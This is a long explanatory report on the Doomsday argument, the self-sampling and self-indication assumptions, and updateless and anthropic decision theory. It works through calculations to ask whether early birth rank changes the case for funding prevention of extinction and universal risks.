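# Updateless decision theory and the Doomsday argument: does it favour preventing extinction risks?

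## The Doomsday argument and the decision it raises

The Doomsday argument is a case, based on probability, that human extinction is probably nearer than a survey of the known dangers would suggest. It starts from the fact that some 60 billion people have lived so far, while many trillions might live in the future if things go well. The physicist Brandon Carter came up with the argument but did not publish it; the philosopher John Leslie did so in 1989.

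Most of the literature since then concerns whether the reasoning is sound. A smaller part concerns whether being early in history gives people a reason to spend more on preventing extinction, less, or the same as they would have anyway. The answer depends on how they make decisions as well as on what they believe. For instance, someone who follows updateless decision theory does not revise any probabilities on learning their place in history, and acts on whichever rule looked best beforehand.

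### The argument step by step

The Carter-Leslie version needs only two possible histories. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, uses the usual numbers, in which humanity either dies out after a total of 200 billion people or lasts until 200 trillion have lived. These are the short history, S, and the long history, L. The size ratio, R, is the number of people in the long history divided by the number in the short one, here 1000. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, think R could easily reach a billion, since a surviving humanity might colonize other planets.

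You then need prior probabilities P(S) and P(L), which add up to 1. These are the chances you would give the two histories after thinking about nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and so on, but before thinking about your own place in the sequence.

Your birth rank, your place in the order of all humans ever born, is around 60 billion. Estimates run from about 50 to 100 billion, but the difference doesn't affect the argument because any of these figures puts you among the first 200 billion. Your rank is self-locating evidence, meaning information about who, where or when you are rather than what the world as a whole is like. Everybody in the short history is among the first 200 billion, but only one person in a thousand in the long history is. So if you may regard yourself as a randomly chosen human, your low rank was certain given S and had a probability of only 1/R given L.

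The last step is Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability on new evidence. You multiply each prior by the chance of the evidence on that hypothesis, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. The long history gets P(L)/R, the short one keeps P(S), and after multiplying top and bottom by R you have

P(L | low birth rank) = P(L) / (P(L) + P(S)R)

If the prior odds are even, with P(L) = P(S) = 1/2, and R = 1000, the long history has a posterior probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 500), which is 1/1001. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* gives the probability of early doom in the same case as 1000/1001.

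Learning your birth rank divides the odds on a long history by R, whatever they were before. Bostrom starts with a probability of 5 percent for the short history and ends with about 98 percent. Alexey Turchin (2018), in *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, repeats an example in which nuclear war has a prior probability of 1 percent and R is 100, and the update raises that probability to just over 50 percent. If R is 1000, even a short history that starts with about one chance in a thousand ends at even odds.

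Bostrom's urn example makes this reasoning look like common sense. One urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and you don't know which is which. You toss a coin to pick an urn, draw a ball from it at random, and get number 7. You should now be 99.999 percent sure that you have the small urn. The Doomsday argument is the same inference with people in place of balls and birth ranks in place of ball numbers.

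Even if all this is right, what follows is a shift in probability and no proof that the end is near. Someone who was extremely confident of a long future can remain fairly confident, as Bostrom notes in his account of Leslie. (Richard Gott's version of 1993 predicts how long humanity will last from its age alone, and Bostrom rejects it because it leaves out the prior probabilities.)

### Random observers, actual and possible

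The urn example includes a real random draw, but nobody drew you from an urn of humans. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) takes the place of the draw. Under SSA, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, which for the calculation above is all humans, past and future. This doesn't require a real lottery. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare SSA to the Monty Hall puzzle, where you may give each of three doors a chance of 1/3 without believing that anyone used a random device to hide the prize.

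SSA's conclusions can depend heavily on who belongs in the reference class, as the physicist Ken Olum (2002) shows in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten humans, in rooms 1 to 10. On tails he creates the same ten humans and adds 990 chimpanzees in further rooms. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, SSA gives heads a probability of about 0.99, even though you know you are not a chimpanzee. If they don't, the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

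The choice of reference class also affects what "doom" means. Bostrom's *FAQ* defines doomsday as the point after which no members of the reference class exist. If the class is defined narrowly enough, humanity could reach doomsday by evolving into something better.

Brewer and colleagues think the problem is only apparent. They argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, though their arguments are intuitive and they leave the formal theory for later. On their account, you can apply the Doomsday argument to both *Homo sapiens* and the whole genus *Homo*, and in each case a total population of N gets a weight of 1/N. This helps somewhat with consistency, but it does not remove the doomsday shift.

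The self-indication assumption (SIA) does avoid the Doomsday conclusion. Under SIA you reason as if you were a random draw from all observers who might exist, which favours worlds with more observers in your situation. Olum illustrates this with a version of the coin toss that has no chimpanzees, where there are ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, each in a numbered room. Under SSA you give heads a probability of 1/2 before looking at your room number, and about 0.99 once you see that it is 10 or lower. Under SIA you start by giving tails about 0.99, because a thousand possible people would be right to guess tails and only ten would be right to guess heads. Seeing a room number of 10 or lower then brings you back to 1/2.

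The cancellation is exact, and it takes two lines to show. Write N(S) and N(L) for the number of people in each history.

- Taking your existence into account, you multiply the priors by the number of people, which gives P(S) × N(S) and P(L) × N(L).
- Taking your exact birth rank into account, you multiply by the chance of having that rank, 1/N(S) in the short history and 1/N(L) in the long one. What remains is P(S) and P(L).

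With even priors and R = 1000, the fact that you exist lifts the long history from 1/2 to 1000/1001, and your birth rank drops it to 1/2 again. Whatever you thought about pandemics and asteroids before, you still think. (Bostrom originally used "SIA" for the first of these two steps alone, as GreaterWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* points out, so older papers need some care.)

Whether to accept SIA depends on whether your existence is evidence about how many people there are. Olum illustrates this with two experiments on subjects who wait in a large pool. In the first, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to pull ten or a thousand people from the pool at random. Being picked is then strong evidence for a thousand, and a low room number merely cancels it. In the second, she guarantees you a place however the coin falls, so being picked is no evidence either way, and a low room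 number is strong evidence for ten. Olum thinks that being born resembles the first experiment, because in the second most of the thousand subjects have no such guarantee and can't reason as you do, whereas humans are all in the same position. To defend the Doomsday argument against him, you would have to hold that you were going to exist whichever history came about, which is a strange thing to believe.

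SIA also has an awkward consequence, which Bostrom calls the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose physicists are undecided between two theories of the cosmos, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA would tell them that the larger theory is a trillion times more likely and that they don't need to run an experiment to decide between the two. Olum mostly accepts this, but adds that a theory of a very large universe may deserve a prior that shrinks in proportion to the size it proposes. Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds the arguments for SIA flawed or at best inconclusive.

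The idea behind the cancellation goes back to the philosopher Dennis Dieks in 1992. According to Bostrom's notes in the Anthropic Preprint Archive's *The Doomsday Argument*, Dieks was probably first but did not include the calculation showing that the cancellation is exact. Bostrom also calls him a closet supporter of SIA who would vigorously deny it. In *The Probability of Doom*, Dieks (2001) instead objects that the Doomsday argument only relates a prior to a posterior and does not establish what either number should be. In *Reasoning about the future*, Dieks (2007) argues that our ordinary estimates of the danger already reflect the fact that we live now. If he is right, updating on our place in history counts that fact twice.

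The wider dispute is still open. Neal (2006) drops the 1/N weighting in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* and gets no doomsday shift. Twenty years later, Brewer and colleagues restore the weighting.

### Believing, betting and preventing

Given the same evidence, someone who accepts SSA can put the chance of a short history at 1000/1001, while someone who accepts SIA can put it at 1/2. The first person need not care more about preventing extinction, because an answer to how probable extinction is, how to bet on it, or whether to pay to prevent it does not settle the other two questions.

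Suppose God repeats the toss with ten or a thousand people many times, and everyone in rooms 1 to 10 stakes $9 to win $1 on heads. Each toss puts exactly ten people in those rooms, however the coin lands, so half of the bets lose and the average loss is $4 per bet, even though a 0.99 probability of heads would make the bet look favourable. Leslie also gives even odds when many batches of people really exist, but he rejects the idea that we should find the probability for a single batch by asking which bets would pay over endless repetitions. Olum replies that something must be wrong with a method of computing probabilities that yields odds so far from the ones a bettor should use.

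The terms of the bet also matter. Turchin points to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether a woman wakes once or twice, with no memory of the earlier waking. The best odds for her to bet at depend on whether she can accumulate winnings from both wakings. A bet on human extinction is also flawed because nobody would be left to collect the winnings if extinction happened.

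Preventing extinction is different again, because its value depends on how much the effort would lower the risk. Two people might both put the chance of extinction at 90 percent, but if one thinks the disaster is unstoppable and the other thinks a modest program would avert it, only the second has a reason to fund the program. Leslie hoped that the argument would move people to take precautions, and Bostrom agrees that effective precautions would lower the risk. Turchin goes further and suggests that we can define the right level of prevention much better than the probability of doom. From here on, this report focuses on prevention and discusses the other two only where they bear on it.

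Deciding whether the Doomsday argument favours preventing extinction risks requires a decision theory, and the two standard ones can disagree. Under causal decision theory (CDT) you choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT) you choose the act that would be the best news about the world.

Olum discusses a case, taken from Bostrom, in which CDT and EDT recommend different actions. A nearby star has a 90 percent chance of becoming a supernova, which would do great damage on Earth but leave survivors. The plan is for humanity to commit to a huge program of space colonization, to be carried out only if the star explodes. An explosion would then lead to many more humans, so our low birth rank is evidence against it. If the program would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand, the formula above lowers the chance of an explosion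 from 90 percent to under 1 percent. A follower of CDT sees no point in the plan, since it has no effect on the star. A follower of EDT who accepts SSA should consider adopting the plan very good news, and so adopt it. Olum considers this ridiculous and counts it against the Doomsday argument.

The decision also depends on what one values. A total utilitarian values the sum of everyone's welfare, and an average utilitarian values the welfare per person. Suppose that people's lives are good, and equally good in both histories. If R is 1000, a total utilitarian values the long history a thousand times as much as the short one, while an average utilitarian values them equally.

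Turchin's proposal concerns universal risks, which are dangers that every civilization meets at some stage, unlike those peculiar to Earth, such as the eruption of a particular volcano. His candidates include resource depletion, artificial intelligence, and dangerous technology within reach of ever smaller groups. His emphasis on these risks comes from the universal doomsday argument, a variant of the Doomsday argument for a universe with many civilizations. This report examines his claim that preventing universal risks is the most reasonable response to the Doomsday argument, and that updateless decision theory would recommend it too. Turchin discusses updateless decision theory only in one sentence and a short appendix, in a draft whose title page warns of possible errors.

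## How updateless decision theory treats being early in history

Updateless decision theory began as a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Towards a New Decision Theory* by Wei Dai (2009). Dai drew on several ideas circulating there, hoping for a theory less prone to paradox than existing ones. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post dates from 13 August 2009 and does not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

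### Choosing a policy in advance

Dai asks you to imagine that you are a program, S, which receives an input X and returns an output Y. X contains all your memories and everything you currently sense, and Y is your decision. The universe is a larger program that runs S. Since you don't know which universe you live in, you have a list of candidate world programs, any of which may run S on the same input once, many times or never.

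Returning output Y has consequences wherever a world program runs S on input X or contains a differently written program that always gives the same answers as S. Dai calls these logical consequences. Causal decision theory (CDT) leaves them out because your choice does not cause what a distant duplicate does.

You also need preferences about how the worlds turn out. If what you want in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another, these preferences can be represented by a probability for each world and a utility for each way it could turn out. The probabilities are the prior, and S never revises them. When S receives X, it can ignore any world where its answer to X makes no difference. But it doesn't set that world's probability to zero and scale up the others, as someone applying Bayes' rule would.

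Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier. You have $100, and Omega, a very good predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for the $100. On tails, Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. If you update on that, paying just loses you $100. But before the toss, assuming that Omega is never wrong, a policy of paying leaves you with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for a policy of refusing. So the updateless agent pays. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that followers of CDT and EDT typically refuse, although both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough.

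An updateless agent can still learn. In Dai's second example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. The best policy, judged before the first draw, is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. The policy contains a response to every possible sequence of draws, so the agent only has to look up the one that matches the draws it has seen.

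Dai's original version, now known as UDT1, picks the best output for the single input it has received. Dai fixed a bug in it in February 2010. The wiki entry illustrates the bug with an agent who sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenter simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT1 agent who starts out convinced that its counterpart will take $10 will also take $10. The repaired version, UDT1.1, compares whole policies, each of which specifies a choice for both results of the toss. Always taking $20 pays $20, always taking $10 pays $10, and choosing differently depending on the coin pays nothing, so a UDT1.1 agent always takes $20.

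McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the UDT1.1 rule as a formula:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

- f is a policy, which assigns an output to every input the agent might receive.
- E is a list of histories, one for each world program, and the sum runs over all such lists.
- M(f, E) is the probability that these histories would come about if the agent followed f.
- U(E) is the utility of those histories taken together.

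The agent finds the policy f* with the highest EU and, when X arrives, returns f*(X). In the examples below, a policy settles what happens in each world, so the formula reduces to

EU(f) = Σ P(w) × U(w, f)

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, f) is how good that world is if everyone who decides by f follows it.

Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how to build one. The wiki entry, last edited in 2025, still lists this as unfinished work. This gap makes little difference in a puzzle with a coin and two identical copies, but it matters for real decisions about extinction, where M has to cover how many other people's choices would change along with yours.

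### Beauty and the coupon

The Sleeping Beauty problem is the usual test case for decisions of this kind. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday. If a fair coin lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she doesn't remember Monday. The problem is to determine how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

"Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake up. "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of wakings follow heads. If you count each waking as an observer, halfers are applying SSA and thirders are applying SIA. Recent papers still disagree. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) concludes that 1/2 is the only correct answer, while *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) sides with the philosopher Adam Elga, who argued for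 1/3 in 2000.

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, declines to choose between them and asks what Beauty should do. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a version of UDT for problems with copies or uncertain positions, and it uses only the non-anthropic probabilities, here 1/2 for each side of the coin. Every time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay? (Armstrong assumes that twice as much money is twice as good.)

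Suppose that Beauty is a total utilitarian and thinks about this on Sunday. If her policy is to buy at price x, then on heads she buys one worthless coupon and loses x. On tails she buys two coupons and makes 1 − x on each. Her expected gain is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive at any price below £2/3. Now suppose that she is an average utilitarian who treats her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people. On tails the average gain is 1 − x, however many of her there are, so her expected gain is

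1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

and she should buy only below £1/2. If the coupon costs 60 pence, the total utilitarian expects to gain 10 pence by always buying and the average utilitarian expects to lose 10 pence. They act differently even though they agree on every probability.

The two cut-off prices match those of a thirder and a halfer who each consider only the coupon in front of her. A thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and will pay up to £2/3 for the coupon, while a halfer will pay up to £1/2. In Armstrong's theory, the cut-off depends on Beauty's values rather than on whether she uses SIA or SSA to assign probabilities.

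So you can't infer Beauty's probabilities from what she buys. Armstrong points out that someone who combines EDT with SSA generally makes the same decisions as someone who combines CDT with SIA. For example, a halfer who follows EDT gives tails a probability of only 1/2, but she treats her decision to buy as evidence that she also buys at the other waking, so she counts two coupons on tails and will pay up to £2/3 for each. A thirder who follows CDT counts one coupon but gives tails a probability of 2/3, so she will also pay up to £2/3.

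*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz 2025) describes a well-known attempt to show that halfers bet irrationally, in a version Hitchcock published in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins slightly more than $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. Each time she wakes, because she is a halfer, she accepts another bet that wins slightly more than $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She ends up about $5 poorer either way, since on heads she loses $15 and wins about $10, and on tails she wins about $15 and loses $10 twice.

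Armstrong thinks that arguments like this one rely on an unstated assumption about how much Beauty's selves at different wakings care about each other. The two losses on tails total $20 only if they come from shared money, or if Beauty adds up the losses of both selves. If she averages them, or cares only about the self who is awake, she gets a different figure. This objection holds for the coupon, but Beauty normally has only one bank account, which makes Hitchcock's losses real.

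Abramowitz objects instead to maximizing expected money. If Beauty can stake any share of her wealth at even odds, she maximizes its expected value by betting everything on tails every time. She ends up with either eight times her money or nothing, and if she keeps repeating the experiment she is certain to go bankrupt eventually. If she maximizes long-run growth instead, she bets nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at each waking. She gets this answer whether she plans on Sunday with a probability of 1/2 for heads or decides on waking with a probability of 1/3, so her advance plan and her choice in the moment agree. The criticism applies to Armstrong's assumption about money, but it has less force when the stakes are lives, because a total utilitarian adds those up by definition.

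An average utilitarian Beauty has a cut-off of £1/2 only if she averages over just her own selves. If she also cares about ten other people, the average runs over 11 people on heads and 12 on tails, and she will pay up to about 65 pence. As the number of others grows, her limit approaches £2/3, the same as a total utilitarian's. Armstrong compares this to the reference class problem in SSA, where adding irrelevant observers (such as Olum's chimpanzees) changes the probabilities.

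### Linked decisions

Armstrong derives these results from three principles.

- **Anthropic diachronic consistency:** an agent can commit to a future decision, unless the later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty can bind her Monday and Tuesday selves on Sunday, but on Monday she can't bind her Tuesday self.
- **Irrelevant outside details:** if identical agents face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide alike, however they got into the situation.
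- **Irrelevant inside details:** if two situations offer the same possible combinations of linked decisions, and each combination is worth the same to each agent, the agents should decide alike in both.

The first principle is enough for the coupon calculations above. The second covers the "incubator" version, in which there is no Sunday Beauty and a machine creates one person on heads or two on tails, in identical rooms. Being early in history is more like the incubator, since nobody existed before the first humans to make commitments on everyone's behalf. Applying Armstrong's reasoning to extinction therefore requires both principles. You could accept the first, that people should keep their own commitments, and still doubt that they should keep commitments nobody made.

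Armstrong needs the third principle only for selfish agents, and he finds that selfishness can mean two things. Call the two possible people in the incubator Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with equal probability for each, and on tails both exist. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so nothing that happens in a world with only Snow White matters to her. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White on tails, but on heads she cares about whichever of them exists, because that person is psychologically identical to her.

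| What Beauty cares about | Expected gain from always buying at £x | Buys below |
|---|---|---|
| One cause, which receives all profits | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| Total welfare | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| Average welfare of her selves | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, physically | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

The physically selfish agent expects half as much as the total utilitarian but has the same cut-off. Armstrong takes the split as a sign that selfishness is not a stable concept.

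All these calculations assume that the copies decide alike. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show why this matters with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents who can't communicate. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent following CDT treats the other's choice as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so both agents defect. But identical agents can't choose differently, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each. Many decision theorists still hold that defecting is rational here. Soares and Fallenstein favour cooperating, even with an opponent who matches your choice only 90 percent of the time, in which case cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

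For agents who are not identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming because two agents who believe it will both cooperate, while "we will decide differently" is not, because two agents who believe it will both defect. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities.

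Agents' decisions can stay linked despite small differences between the agents. Suppose each copy of Beauty has an independent 50 percent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5 pence. The copies can still count on deciding alike when the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it, but not in between. Larger differences are harder to handle. Armstrong admits that agents who disagree about how to share the gains have to negotiate, and his theory is incomplete until someone supplies a fair way of doing that. Followers of CDT are excluded entirely, because they won't treat their decisions as linked to anyone else's.

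### The philosopher's bet

The presumptuous philosopher uses SIA to tell physicists that the more populous universe is almost certainly the real one, but his case looks different once he has to act. In Armstrong's version, physics alone makes the two universes equally likely, and the larger one has a trillion trillion times as many observers. The effect disappears unless the number of philosophers grows with the population, so Armstrong puts one philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger.

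Suppose each philosopher can bet on the larger universe. A philosopher who is a total utilitarian will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one. He doesn't need to think that the larger universe is more probable. If it is real, a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet, and he counts all their winnings. If it isn't, one philosopher loses. A selfish philosopher knows that the others would bet as he does but has no interest in their winnings, so he will only bet at even odds. (By Armstrong's own classification, this must be psychological selfishness, since a physically selfish philosopher would bet like the total utilitarian.)

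Three weeks after proposing the theory, Dai remarked that it converts anthropic problems into ethical ones, and used the same philosopher to explain why. In Dai's version, the experiment costs a dollar, and skipping it will kill someone if the smaller universe is real. The larger universe has a trillion times as many people making the decision, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Whether to skip it depends on whether many tiny benefits can outweigh a death, which is an ethical question. UDT gives you no probability to correct, so if you find the philosopher's conduct outrageous, you have to reconsider how you add up benefits to different people.

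### The prevention model

The same method applies to extinction. The prevention model is this report's own example, and its probabilities are illustrative, not estimates. Humanity is in one of three situations, and the present generation can't tell which. Humanity may be doomed whatever anyone does, safe whatever anyone does, or able to survive only if the present generation pays for a prevention program. As before, the short history contains 200 billion people and the long one 200 trillion, so R = 1000. Lives are equally good in both histories, and one unit is the value of all the lives in the short one.

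| Situation | Prior probability | Value if the present generation pays | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Saved only by paying | 0.3 | 1000 | 1 |

The values in the table leave out the cost of the program, c, which the present generation bears in all three situations. For a total utilitarian, the policy of paying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1000 + 0.3 × 1000 − c, or 800.2 − c units. The policy of not paying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1000 + 0.3 × 1, or 500.5 units. The difference is

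0.3 × 999 − c = 299.7 − c

because survival adds 999 units and paying brings it about with a probability of 0.3. The cost is tiny by comparison. About eight billion people are alive today, which is 4 percent of 200 billion, so even if the program took away everything good in their lives it would cost only 0.04 units.

Of the probabilities, only the 0.3 chance that paying makes the difference affects this result. If the probability of doomed were 0.6 and that of safe were 0.1, the chance of a short history without the program would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, but paying would still be worth 299.7 units minus the cost.

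Suppose the people deciding notice that their birth rank is around 60 billion. In Dai's terms, this is an input to which the policy must assign an action. But the first 200 billion people exist in all three situations, so every world program produces this input and S cannot ignore any of them. The policy "pay if you are early" has the same consequences in each situation as it had before anyone looked at a birth rank, and it is still worth 299.7 − c. People born after the first 200 billion exist only if humanity has already survived, so they have nothing to decide. R affects only how much survival adds, not the probabilities. If R were a billion, survival would add 999,999,999 units.

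By contrast, evidence that turns up in only some of the situations can allow a better policy. If astronomers would find an asteroid on a collision course only where prevention is needed, then the policy "pay if they find one" saves the same 999 units with the same probability and avoids the cost in the other two situations.

The model treats the present generation as a single agent, which assumes that its members' decisions are linked. One person's contribution is unlikely to decide whether the program goes ahead, and a follower of causal decision theory would take everyone else's contribution as given. An updateless agent counts the contributions of everyone who reasons the same way. If there are enough of these people to fund the program, the calculation holds for each of them. If there are only a few thousand, their contributions can't fund the program, and the 0.3 falls to almost nothing.

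An average utilitarian would get a very different figure from the same table, and so might an agent who updates on being early. For the updateless total utilitarian, the Doomsday argument does not change how strong the reason to pay is.

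## The case that an updateless agent should prevent risks common to all civilizations

The prevention model gives an updateless total utilitarian a strong reason to prevent extinction, but no reason to work on one kind of risk over another. Turchin thinks updateless decision theory (UDT) would recommend working on risks common to all civilizations ahead of others.

### Turchin's argument

Turchin never sets the argument out in full, but his sentence on UDT and the appendix behind it fit together like this:

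1. Agents who reason alike about the Doomsday argument will decide alike, whatever their names, locations or dates of birth.
2. None of them should discount its own prevention efforts because of its special position in time.
3. If every civilization at risk works on prevention, a larger share of civilizations will survive.
4. The risks most likely to end civilizations are universal ones.
5. So an agent who follows UDT should work on preventing universal risks.

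Premise 1 comes from functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT in which you treat yourself as a random example of the reasoning processes with the same setup as yours. Turchin thinks that your name, sex and location don't usually affect how you think about the Doomsday argument, so people who think about it the same way will do what you do.

Under Premise 2, you should ignore only doubt that comes purely from being early, such as "most people with my birth rank are in short histories, so whatever I fund will probably fail". If engineers test a method of deflecting asteroids and it fails, you should still doubt the method. In the prevention model, this means keeping the chance that paying makes the difference at 0.3, not acting as if the program were certain to work.

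Turchin compares preventing universal risks with other responses to the Doomsday argument. People could try random strategies, because the sensible ones have presumably failed other civilizations. They could change their birth rank or their knowledge of it, by keeping the population small or by creating many simulations of the past whose inhabitants can't tell how many people came before them. They could also do more research on the Doomsday argument. He prefers prevention because it "causally increases survivability even if DA [the Doomsday argument] is false".

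In Bostrom's UN++ thought experiment, which works like the supernova plan Olum discusses, a world government tries to make a disaster less likely by resolving to increase the population tenfold if it happens. Turchin compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a box only if it foresaw that you would leave a second, smaller sum alone. UDT recommends leaving the smaller sum, and perhaps it would recommend the resolution too. But nobody could find a causal mechanism by which the resolution works, and Turchin doubts that such schemes have any practical use. A vaccine, by contrast, can stop a pandemic whether or not anyone's birth rank is evidence of anything.

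Uncertainty about whether the Doomsday argument is valid is a good argument for prevention. Turchin puts the probability that it is valid at about 0.4, a figure he gets by imagining a prediction market among researchers. In the worst case for prevention, where it achieves nothing if the Doomsday argument is valid, the program in the prevention model is still worth 0.6 × 299.7, or about 180 units, minus a cost of at most 0.04.

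However, the argument does not depend on UDT, since a follower of causal decision theory could also make it. It also does not favour preventing universal risks over others, since deflecting an asteroid that happens to be heading for Earth would increase our chance of survival even if the Doomsday argument is false. The preference for preventing universal risks has to come from premise 4.

### The universal doomsday argument

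The support for premise 4 comes from cosmology. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) start from the theory of inflation, which implies that space is infinite. They argue that only finitely many histories can occur in a region of a given size, so every physically possible history occurs infinitely often. The universe would then contain infinitely many civilizations like ours, some of which die out early while others colonize their galaxies.

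This defeats the original Doomsday argument, even for someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption (SSA). If you could be anyone in any of these civilizations, your odds of being in a long-lived one are R times higher because each has R times as many people. Your low birth rank then reduces those odds by a factor of R. The two effects cancel, much as they do under the self-indication assumption (SIA), except that here the extra people really exist. Your chance of being in a long-lived civilization is therefore the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived.

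But your birth rank is still evidence about the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived. If long-lived civilizations were common, nearly everyone would live late in one of them, and you don't. So you should think they are rarer than you otherwise would, and that every civilization, including ours, is less likely to last. Knobe and colleagues call this universal doomsday.

Knobe and colleagues illustrate the difference with asteroids. Whether a particular asteroid is on course to hit Earth has no bearing on what happens to other civilizations, so the argument gives you no reason to think a collision course more likely. But the total number of asteroids in the solar system may depend on how planetary systems form in general, and if that process leaves large numbers of asteroids everywhere, civilizations everywhere will have shorter lives. They therefore advise worrying more about the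 number of undetected asteroids than about the orbit of each one. Similarly, they advise worrying less about whether a given nearby star will explode than about whether supernovas are deadlier than people believe.

Gerig and colleagues work out how strong the effect is. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, and suppose that a short-lived civilization has N people in total and a long-lived one has RN. The average number of people per civilization is N(1 − f) + RNf. Every civilization, short-lived or long-lived, has exactly N people among its first N. So the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of these early people is

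N / (N(1 − f) + RNf) = 1 / (1 + f(R − 1))

If no civilizations are long-lived, everybody is early, so the chance of being early is 1. If all of them are long-lived, the chance is 1/R, as in the original argument. It falls quickly as the share of long-lived civilizations rises from zero. With R = 1000, it is already down to about 9 percent if one civilization in a hundred is long-lived.

Once you have updated on this likelihood, your civilization's chance of a long future is the average value of f under the new probabilities. The answer depends a great deal on the prior. Here are three priors that all give a civilization a 1/2 chance of a long future before you consider your birth rank, with R = one million:

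| What you believe about f beforehand | Chance of a long future after updating |
|---|---|
| Exactly half of all civilizations are long-lived | 1/2 |
| Every value of f from 0 to 1 is equally likely | about 7 percent |
| Either all civilizations are long-lived or none are | about one in a million |

In the first row, you already know f, so you can't learn anything more about it. The second row uses the uniform prior, for which Gerig and colleagues derive a chance of 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. The third row is the original Doomsday argument, which you get by assuming that all civilizations share the same fate.

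Gerig and colleagues think a uniform prior is reasonable for people with little information about the threats they face. But it is also reasonable to be unsure how many threats there are. Suppose a fraction q of civilizations survives each threat, so that a fraction q^N survives N of them (N is now a number of threats), and the prior probability of N threats is (1 − s)s^N. With q = 1/2 and s = 3/4, you expect three threats, and your prior chance of surviving them all is (1 − s)/(1 − sq), which is 0.4. (The paper gives 0.8, but that doesn't follow from its formula.) If R is one billion, updating on being early reduces the chance to about 4 in a million.

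The drop is so large because this prior probability falls fairly slowly as the number of threats grows. Each extra threat lowers the prior probability by only a quarter, but it halves the share of civilizations that survive. Before the update, three threats are about 130 times as likely as twenty. But in a universe with twenty threats, only one civilization in a million is long-lived, so an early birth rank is much less surprising. After the update, twenty threats are about a thousand times as likely as three. If the prior probability instead falls off like a bell curve, with about the same average number of threats, the chance of survival is around 2 percent.

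The universal doomsday argument can be anything from mildly discouraging to nearly as bad as the original Doomsday argument, depending on how much prior probability you gave to very dangerous universes. In response to it, Gerig and colleagues recommend spending considerable resources on diverting known threats and on exploring and colonizing space, which is less specific than Turchin's advice.

Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, pointed out a mistake in the 2006 version of the argument. Knobe and colleagues applied Bayes' rule directly to the frequency of short-lived civilizations. In their priors, "short-lived" describes a civilization picked at random from the universe, whereas in their likelihoods it describes our own. The first row of the table shows why this matters. If you knew for certain that half of all civilizations were long-lived, their formula would still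 imply that almost none were, although nobody's birth rank could change a frequency you already knew.

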